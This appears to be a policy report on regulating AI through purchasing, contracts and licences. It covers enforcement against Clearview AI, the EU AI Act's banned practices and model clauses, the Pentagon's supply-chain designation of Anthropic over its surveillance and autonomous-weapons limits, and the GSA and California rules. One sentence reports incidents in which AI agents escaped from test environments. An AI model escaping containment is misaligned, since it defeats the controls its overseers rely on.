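American law has also limited whom Clearview can sell to. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent. SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine* reports that the settlement stopped Clearview from selling its main database to private clients anywhere in the United States. Unlike the European regulators, the plaintiffs could ask a local court to enforce the settlement against a company that did business there.

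The settlement left a large market open. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs recently sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, without inviting competing bids. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the bureau had been using the service for months before it published the procurement notice. US immigration authorities are also customers, and Cushing and Masnick of the blog Techdirt describe them as "throwing money at" the company. Clearview is privately owned and does not have to publish its revenue, so it is hard to tell how much these purchases are worth to it.

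A separate class action over people's photographs is unresolved. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement that *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) calls "creative". Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges considered its benefits for some class members "meager". They also objected that nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to it before the lower court approved it.

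### Penalties on buyers as a substitute

These cases give some support to punishing buyers when a regulator cannot reach the seller. The Swedish police had a known address, a compliance officer and a duty to follow court rulings. IMY's fine on the police was less than 1% of the Dutch fine on Clearview, but it came with orders that a domestic authority could hardly ignore. The fine was probably a weak deterrent, since it only moved money from one part of the Swedish state to another. Bad publicity and the managers' embarrassment may have mattered more.

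However, IMY imposed the fine 11 months after the police stopped using the app. The fine may have discouraged other police forces, but there is no count of European police use before and after it to show this. Regulators also found the Swedish case only because journalists wrote about it, and the Finnish case only because the police reported it. An officer who used a free account on a private phone might escape notice. Buyers who care less about the law, such as private detectives or stalkers, would be harder to deter, although Clearview says it serves only professional clients.

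Punishing buyers also did little to change what Clearview builds. Its database kept growing after European police stopped using it, and in 2022 the British regulator found no sign that the company had tried to exclude UK residents. An American agency can still upload a photograph of a Swede and find matches. The EU's AI Act now bans untargeted collection of facial images for such databases, but regulators have the same trouble enforcing it against an American company.

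European buyers provide too little of Clearview's income to pressure it into deleting Europeans' pictures. Suppose Europe could provide 10% of the company's profits. Clearview would lose that 10% if the market closed, but by its own account it might lose the whole business if it deleted the pictures, so it would rationally give up the market. Penalties on buyers would be more likely to work against a company that made most of its money in Europe.

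Losing access to Clearview also hinders the investigations that officers had hoped to help. The Swedish police argued that face matching could be absolutely necessary to identify an abused child. The court did not rule that out but found that, without a prior legal assessment, the police could not show it had been necessary here. Wolfsen instead proposes that police use face recognition only in exceptional cases, with software and a database that they manage themselves under a regulator's supervision (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). Such a database would contain far fewer faces than Clearview's, so it would protect more people's privacy but identify fewer victims.

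## The EU's prohibited AI practices in contracts and model licences

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One is building a face database the way Clearview did. Most of the others concern software that companies could sell openly to employers, schools, public bodies or the police. Regulators have barely begun to enforce the bans, so the bans' effect still depends largely on suppliers, their customers and the developers of the underlying models.

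### What Article 5 bans

The table follows the list that Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2025), gives in its introduction to the Act. Apart from Clearview, the examples are invented.

| Banned practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | An app uses hidden techniques to push people into ruinous purchases |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty | A talking toy urges children to try dangerous stunts |
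| Social scoring | A city denies people housing support because they do little voluntary work |
| Predicting crimes from profiling alone | Police label someone a likely thief because of their personality and nationality |
| Untargeted collection of facial images for databases | Clearview copies photographs from the internet |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre scores its staff's voices for anger |
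| Using biometric data to infer sensitive traits | A camera guesses shoppers' religion from their faces |
| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Police scan everyone at a festival |

Two further bans, on tools for making fake intimate images and child abuse images, began on 2 December 2026.

Most of the bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so both the supplier and the customer can break the law. The ban on live identification by police covers only use and has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person.

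As with nudification tools, the maximum fine is €35m or 7% of annual turnover, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act applies the lower of the two figures instead of the higher, so a supplier with a turnover of €10m could be fined at most €700,000. The Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public authorities, so a city that uses a banned system may not risk a fine.

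Three kinds of regulator enforce the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose supplier also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover everyone else. Some countries divide national enforcement further. In Denmark, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the digital agency enforces five of the bans, including the one on inferring emotions. The data protection authority enforces two, and the courts administration handles part of the supervision.

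### Enforcement by late 2026

The bans applied for 18 months before regulators had full powers to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement from 2 August 2025, when the Act's provisions on fines took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026, when the rules on investigating and correcting violations began to apply. The later date better reflects when enforcement became practical, since an authority must be able to investigate before it can impose a fine. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, people harmed by a banned practice could already ask a national court for an injunction.

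Member states had until August 2025 to appoint an authority, but many were slow to do so. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of the 27 on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. In May 2026 the Commission reported that governments were still making appointments. Government representatives had told the Commission that they lacked the practical experience and concrete cases to judge whether the bans worked.

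Denmark had completed the first known inspections for prohibited AI practices by September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). They seem to have included telemarketing companies. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a fine under Article 5 anywhere in the EU. The number of investigations is harder to establish, because regulators often work in private and there seems to be no EU-wide count.

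The best-known case under the AI Act concerns its rules on general-purpose models rather than its prohibited practices. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the Commission's response to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. The AI Office has had powers over both sets of rules since August. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Office's powers to demand documents, test models and order corrective measures.

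### One ban through a sale

Suppose a city wants software that detects anger in people's voices on its telephone helpline. The Act allows the software to alert a supervisor when a caller is furious, but classes that use as high-risk. If the software scores the operators' voices for anger, the city breaks Article 5, and the supplier may too, unless the scoring is for medical or safety purposes.

The ban on emotion recognition applies only when AI infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression. *Forbudt brug af AI*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's guide to the ban, counts joy, sadness and embarrassment as emotions, but not tiredness or pain, which are physical states. According to the guide, the ban exists because AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data and because using it to do so at work can lead to surveillance and discrimination.

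#### Usage terms

A supplier that builds its product on another company's model has to accept that company's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons". The wording is so close to Article 5 that the Act is almost certainly its source. The rule applies to OpenAI's customers everywhere, so an employer in Texas that uses OpenAI's models has to obey it too, even though Texas has no such ban.

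The supplier can repeat the rule in its own contract terms with the city. This takes little effort and lets the supplier keep the operator scores in the product for customers outside the EU. It also lets the supplier blame the city if the city switches the scores on, since doing so would break the contract. The protection is weaker if the supplier's brochure shows a manager ranking operators by mood, because a regulator could treat the brochure as evidence of what the product was for.

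#### The questionnaire

Before signing, the city's procurement staff will probably send the supplier a list of questions. Useful ones include whose voices the software analyses, what labels it attaches to them, and whether anyone can turn on further functions after delivery. Asking whether the product complies with the AI Act would tell the city little, since every supplier will answer yes.

The labels need checking because a supplier can rename a feature without changing it. A score for "engagement" may measure much the same thing as one for enthusiasm. A score for tiredness is lawful if it does measure tiredness. The supplier could also stop analysing voices and search written transcripts for angry words. Under the Commission's guidelines, this ban does not cover text because text is not biometric data, so the operators might lawfully remain under similar surveillance.

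#### The warranty

A general promise that the product complies with applicable law should cover Article 5, but the supplier could argue that the product was lawful and the city misused it. A specific promise is easier to enforce. For example, the supplier could promise that the software does not infer the emotions of the city's staff from their voices or faces and that nobody can configure it to do so. If the city later finds a hidden menu for scoring operators' emotions, it only has to show that the menu exists to prove a breach.

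#### Termination

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are template terms that a public buyer can attach to its main contract. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaches them must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" and inform the buyer. The buyer can audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable period for fixing them, and a supplier that does not fix them in time is "in default by operation of law".

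A period for repairs makes sense for incomplete documentation, but not for a banned function, which the city must stop using at once. The clauses leave the consequences of default to the main contract, so the city's lawyers would have to add a right to suspend the software immediately and to cancel without paying the remaining instalments.

#### The flow-down clause

The city has no contract with the developer of the underlying model, so it would need a flow-down clause to affect that developer. The template contains no such clause, but it does require the supplier to document any third-party pre-trained systems and their licences, which would let the city check whether the model's terms permit the product.

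A small supplier has little chance of changing a large model developer's standard terms, so restrictions usually pass from the developer to the supplier and then to the city. The city's demands may change the supplier's product but are unlikely to change the model.

#### When the customer wants the banned feature

The risk of losing the city's business can deter the supplier only because the city objects to the operator scores. A private call centre may buy the software in order to monitor its operators, so it has no reason to question the supplier or cancel. Then only the fine can deter the supplier. If the supplier's turnover is €10m and it has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected penalty is €7,000. The system harms the operators, who did not sign the contract and may not know what it contains.

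Employees' representatives can sometimes fill the gap. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement by law to introduce technology that monitors staff. A works council that knows about Article 5 has a simple reason to refuse. Staff can also report their employer. The European Commission launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers in 2026, but the complaint tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, so staff might have to find their national authority instead.

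### The EU model clauses

The template clauses come from a group of public-sector buyers supported by the Commission. The group published a first version in September 2023 and an update on 5 March 2025. The clauses are voluntary, and Wall stresses in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that neither public nor private buyers have to use the high-risk template. That template carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and not the Commission's official position.

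The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains two versions for buyers to choose from, along with a commentary. The version for high-risk systems closely follows the Act's duties for them. The supplier must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, provide technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The supplier must also make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose, let staff override or stop it, and check it against these requirements before delivery.

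The light version is for other systems that may still affect people's rights, such as software that helps officials make individual decisions. It covers many of the same subjects, including risk management, data and human oversight. According to Wall, it omits the quality management system, the check before delivery and the detailed audit terms. The helpline would need the high-risk version because it infers callers' emotions.

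#### Do they cover the bans?

No clause in the high-risk version deals with Article 5, though some could cover a banned practice indirectly. The supplier must have a strategy for complying with regulations and must consider "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse" of its system, which could include a manager using an anger detector on staff. But the supplier could formally satisfy these terms without promising that the software lacks a banned function.

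The omission is understandable, because the clauses help public bodies buy lawful systems and a banned system is unlawful whatever the contract contains. Still, a dispute about a banned function would depend on general terms such as the indemnity, which requires the supplier to cover claims from third parties, including regulators, over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights". The city would have to argue that an operator's right not to have their emotions analysed was equivalent to one of these.

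The clauses may be much more useful for the high-risk duties than for the bans, which already apply. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the helpline software, so a city that signs the clauses today can make a supplier accept similar duties a year before the law requires them.

#### Criticism and uptake

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds little practical guidance in the new commentary. His main example is the clause on accuracy and cybersecurity, which refers buyers to two annexes for the requirements, but one is blank and the other is nearly blank. A city that wants accurate software still has to decide what accuracy means, how to measure it and what score is good enough.

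Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2023 version more broadly. The clauses leave the substance to technical standards or negotiation, so he expects the supplier, which knows the technology better, to set terms it can comfortably meet. The few buyers with enough expertise to fill in the annexes hardly need a template. He would give an independent authority the power to approve public purchases of AI.

Wall is more favourable and treats the clauses as a library buyers can pick from. The two positions are compatible, since a buyer can use the clauses as a reminder to ask about accuracy and still not know what answer to accept. Sanchez-Graells's objection is weaker for banned practices, because a promise not to infer employees' emotions needs no accuracy score or technical standard, and a lawyer could write it in a sentence. The template omits such a promise, although it is one of the few terms a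 small town could use without expert help.

It is unclear how many buyers use the clauses. Wall describes them as fast becoming a reliable source of good practice for private contracts too, but gives no figures. The Covington law firm's blog Inside Privacy reports that the group behind the clauses asked public authorities to record their use with Public Sector Tech Watch, an online collection of AI projects. The collection had more than 900 entries in 2025, but these are examples of public bodies using AI and do not show how many used the clauses to buy it.

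### Model licences

When a developer offers its model through an API, customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a customer within minutes and on suspicion alone. If the helpline's supplier depends on such a model, losing access could disable its whole product, including the lawful parts.

The developer first has to notice the violation, and Article 5 makes this difficult. The emotion ban depends on where the speaker works, but a request to analyse an angry voice may not show whether it belongs to a caller or an operator, and the supplier could label every voice "speaker A". This makes the ban hard for one of Kraakman's bouncers to apply. An API developer can more easily stop someone who asks it to guess the religion of people in photographs, because the purpose is clear from the request.

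A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a weaker position to enforce its licence. The licence for Meta's Llama models let Meta terminate the agreement if a user broke its terms, after which the user had to delete the files. To sue a user who kept them, Meta would first have to learn about the breach and identify the user. A developer that gave its model away would also struggle to show a financial loss, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

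Some open licences are meant to spread their restrictions through contracts. OpenRAIL-M, which the BigScience research project introduced in 2022, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on the model to impose the same limits on the next user. Despite this flow-down clause, a developer three steps removed from the last user may not know who that user is. Other developers impose no limits on use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything as long as copies include the licence text.

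The Act exempts some free and open-source AI systems from other duties, but Article 5's bans apply whatever the licence. A supplier that builds an operator-scoring tool on DeepSeek's model breaks EU law without breaching DeepSeek's licence. If OpenAI cuts the supplier off, a model like DeepSeek's is an obvious replacement, so API terms work best against suppliers that would find switching expensive.

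#### Licences that exclude the EU

A few developers have withheld open models from European companies altogether. Meta's September 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, no rights to the model's image-reading versions. The 2025 terms for Llama 4 did the same. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models.

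Article 5 probably did not cause Meta's exclusion, although these exclusions look like the strongest possible response to a ban. In July 2024 Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, and Axios reported that its concern was training models on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The licence also let people in the EU use finished products that contained the models, so an American company could still sell Europeans an app built on Llama. Meta would have had little reason to allow this if it had feared banned uses in Europe.

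The exclusion also restricted the wrong companies for that purpose. It barred a Spanish hospital from using the model to build a lawful tool for reading scans, while someone who wanted to infer employees' emotions could copy the weights and ignore the licence.

### What companies changed

The clearest documented response to Article 5 is a change in contracts. In January 2025, shortly before the bans began, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company had reviewed products already on the market and updated its internal policies. It had also rewritten its customer terms to make clear that customers could not engage in banned practices, and added an explicit prohibition of social scoring. Microsoft wanted to present itself as a law-abiding supplier, but anyone could check the new terms, which it linked directly to the Act.

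Crampton named no product that Microsoft had withdrawn because of the bans. Banning social scoring changes little for Microsoft if no customer was using its models that way. There is still no well-documented case of another company closing a product and citing Article 5 as the reason. Smaller suppliers may have removed features without announcing it, since admitting that a product once inferred employees' emotions could draw a regulator's attention or a lawsuit.

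Several companies had abandoned this kind of technology before the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add the emotion ban to the draft Act. HireVue, an American company that sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. A privacy group had complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the company had concluded that facial analysis added little to its predictions. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would remove emotion inference from its Azure Face service, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are.

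European data protection law had also begun to restrict the practice. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250m forints, then worth more than €600,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank had used the results partly to assess its staff. A bank that switched off such a system in 2025 might therefore have been responding to Article 5, the Hungarian fine or both.

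Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the European and American versions of the same product. If a supplier removed operator scores only in Europe, around February 2025, Article 5 would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would also have to check whether the supplier had added a transcript-based score to the European version at the same time, because operators would then have gained little from the ban.

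## US federal purchasing rules and the exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain. The department objected to Anthropic's terms, which barred it from using the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. No law forbids making, selling or using Claude. A large buyer can therefore press a developer to weaken or strengthen its safeguards without any ban.

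### The dispute over two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m. It had loosened its usual terms to let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but it kept the two limits. These limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

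In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to negotiate over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst can follow only a few people this way, but an AI system might follow millions. Such surveillance could be lawful, so the Pentagon's terms could allow what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

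The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on its use of AI. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would imply that it was essential to national security.

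Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, Hegseth's ban was a much greater threat to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between the two.

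### Two designations under two laws

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters that designated it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. An article in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. The statutes overlap, but they differ in scope and in which court hears a challenge.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology for the Pentagon more generally, including products with embedded software |
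| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

#### The California case

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

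Lin's final ruling in August mostly favored Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that argument and said Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin doubted that officials believed this, because the under secretary who had called Anthropic a hostile party emailed Amodei on 4 March to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

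#### The D.C. Circuit case

The designation under section 4713 stayed in force after the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

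On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that a supply chain risk requires ill intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority rejected this argument by reading the statute's verbs neutrally, so that to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, complains that this treats an open licensing term like an attack. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would count as a risk.

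The two rulings interpret different statutes, and only section 3252 mentions an adversary, so they conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict on the Constitution, because Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

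### What contractors had to stop doing

Hegseth announced that military contractors had to end all business with Anthropic. Wiley reports that government lawyers soon told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude commercially or for other federal agencies. The lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the wider boycott.

An engineering company that makes navigation software for the Pentagon and also designs parts for airlines cannot deliver navigation software with Claude built into it, but its airline division can keep using Claude. It is less clear whether its programmers can use Claude to write some of the navigation code, since the Pentagon would then receive the code but not the model. The government conceded that section 3252 allowed this if the company had an ordinary licence. But A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown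 continues* warns that section 4713 might not, because the related contract clause forbids using an excluded supplier's products "as part of the performance" of the contract.

That clause also requires the contractor to make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses the product, report any use within three business days and submit a plan to deal with it within ten. Wiley noted in the spring that the government had not issued a formal exclusion order under the supply chain act, so it was debatable whether these duties had begun, though a cautious contractor would probably comply anyway.

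The engineering company might rationally stop using Claude altogether. Suppose it earns $5m a year in profit from the Pentagon and saves $100,000 a year by using Claude in its airline division. If it sees even a 3% chance of losing that profit because a Pentagon official objects to this lawful use, its expected loss is $150,000, which is more than Claude saves it. Lawyers have encouraged such thinking. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* gives advice from the law firm Blank Rome, which suggested after the September ruling that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Eliminating them would go further than the rule requires, since the rule was never a ban.

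### What Anthropic lost, and what its rivals did

No public figure exists for the revenue Anthropic has lost. The best-documented loss in the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California came when a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about working with it.

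The larger numbers are Anthropic's own projections that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the measures. Still, the growth suggests that the surviving designation, which covers only Pentagon work, did not cripple the company.

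The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100m a year, about 0.7% of the $14bn in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic could afford to refuse, unlike Civitai, which gave way when it lost card payments. The wider boycott might have changed Anthropic's mind, but a court blocked it within a month.

Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions to win Pentagon business before anyone threatened it. It still refused to drop the last two after the designations, so ordinary bargaining changed its terms more than the designations did.

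The effect on other developers is harder to judge. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so some may have had no restrictive terms to change. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. It allowed the Pentagon to use its systems for all lawful purposes but said that the contract and its technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Criticism from its users and staff then led OpenAI to strengthen its terms within days, even though Anthropic's punishment had given it a reason to weaken them. The new wording said that its systems would not intentionally be used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

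The designations may also affect what suppliers say in public. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, outsiders may not learn when a developer gives up a safeguard to win a contract.

### The GSA's clause for AI contracts

In March 2026 the GSA proposed a standard contract clause for AI that could affect every supplier, whereas the Pentagon dispute concerned one company. The proposed clause barred foreign AI components and gave the government the right to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". Anthropic's two limits would have been incompatible with that right, because they could rule out a lawful use.

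The GSA published a revised draft in June and took comments until 3 August. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) describes the draft as an overhaul of how agencies buy large language models. Contractors thought it was better than the March version but wanted more changes. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections.

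One objection was that the clause might exclude open-source AI. A rule about national origin is awkward for open-source products, because people in many countries contribute to them and some of the most popular open models are Chinese. The companies also objected to the "unbiased AI principles", which come from an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. These principles require the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It is much harder for a supplier to prove that an answer about immigration is neutral than to test whether its model gets dates right.

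The clause is now in force. The GSA issued it around the start of October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the usual purchasing regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that officials could use it immediately, while Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives 19 October as the date it took effect. The clause includes some changes that industry groups had requested. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

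### A small vendor's problem

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells agencies software that summarises applications for disability benefits. It sends each application to a large developer's API rather than training its own model. An agency offers the company a $400,000 contract with the two terms from the March draft.

The vendor first has to confirm that the system contains no foreign AI components. It can check its own code, but it does not know whether the developer used a Chinese model to generate training data or included open-source software from abroad. If the vendor asks, the developer may treat the answer as a trade secret. Even if the developer answers, it may still be unclear whether training data counts as a component.

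The vendor must also let the agency use the system for any lawful purpose. The developer's usage policy forbids some lawful purposes, such as certain kinds of surveillance, and the vendor cannot grant rights it does not have. The agency's planned use, summarising benefit applications, would not breach the policy, but the clause also covers lawful uses the agency has not planned. The developer is unlikely to rewrite its policy for a customer this small.

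The vendor could sign anyway and hope nobody checks. But under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If a court treated the whole price as the loss, the tripled damages would be $1.2m. A 5% chance of that has an expected cost of $60,000, which could be more than the profit on the contract.

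The vendor could instead run an open model itself. DeepSeek's licence would be permissive enough, but its model is Chinese and so would fail the rule on foreign components. An American open model might satisfy both terms, but it would also have to be good enough for the task. The vendor could also buy access through a large cloud company that has negotiated special government terms, or give up on federal customers.

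A term like this helps model developers that impose few restrictions, even if the agency has no interest in the uses their competitors forbid. It also helps large suppliers, which can negotiate. Unlike the small European supplier of helpline software, which passes a model developer's restrictions on to its customer, this vendor has to find a developer that imposes none. Vendors that sell to the Pentagon would still have this problem if the GSA changed its wording, because Hegseth's January order requires "any lawful use" terms there too.

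### California's purchasing order

California is using its own purchasing power to strengthen safeguards. On 30 March 2026, four days after Lin's injunction, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. In these certifications, companies would explain how they prevent harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations, including unlawful surveillance.

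The order also allows California's chief information security officer to review a federal decision to label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer considers the label improper, state agencies may continue to buy from that company. Without such a review, state buyers might avoid the company because of the federal label, which would extend the Pentagon's decision to purchases over which it has no authority.

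A vendor can probably sell to both California and the federal government. California is asking about safeguards against unlawful or harmful uses, while the federal terms require vendors to allow lawful ones. The two conflict over uses that are lawful but that a developer considers harmful, such as compiling profiles from purchased location data. State officials may consider a developer that blocks these uses responsible, while federal officials may consider it obstructive. The developer could offer each government a separate version, as Anthropic already did for its military and commercial customers, but a small vendor may be unable to afford two products.

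The California order also has weaknesses. Recommendations do not bind suppliers, and a certificate in which a company describes its own policies can be little more than a promise. The state would need staff who can test whether a product behaves as the supplier claims.

### The government's case for choosing its suppliers

The government's strongest argument is that nobody has a right to sell it software. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor. Officials also answer to an elected president and to Congress, which can restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons by law, whereas Anthropic answers to its owners and directors. If Anthropic's limits prevailed, a private company would in effect decide which lawful military operations could use an important technology.

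Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that the company had expected officials to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack cannot wait for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but even a rare need for permission could matter in combat.

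The Pentagon also has to trust suppliers whose products it cannot fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so this argument for excluding Anthropic depends on whether the company was less trustworthy than its competitors. Anthropic had told the Pentagon which uses it would not permit and had offered to help it move to another supplier, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

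The Pentagon had a reason to instruct its contractors too, because declining to renew a contract would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. That reason applies to military systems, but not to a contractor's commercial work or to civilian agencies. The argument that a buyer may choose its suppliers is convincing for the Pentagon's own purchases, but much weaker as a defence of the February orders.

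### The limits of purchasing as regulation

The government can punish a company much faster through purchasing than through prosecution. To impose a criminal penalty on Anthropic, it would have needed an offence, evidence and a jury's verdict. Instead, Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael completed a four-page risk assessment the following Monday, while still negotiating with Anthropic, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday. Anthropic did not see the assessment until after it sued. A company that could not afford two lawsuits might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

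This speed would be useful against a supplier of banned tools, but the procedure is the same whether the buyer objects to a dangerous product or to a safeguard. The buyer's wishes can also change after an election without a vote on a new law, so a developer that adds a safeguard to please one administration may lose business over it under the next. Legislation is slower, but it would apply to every supplier, however much each needed the contract.

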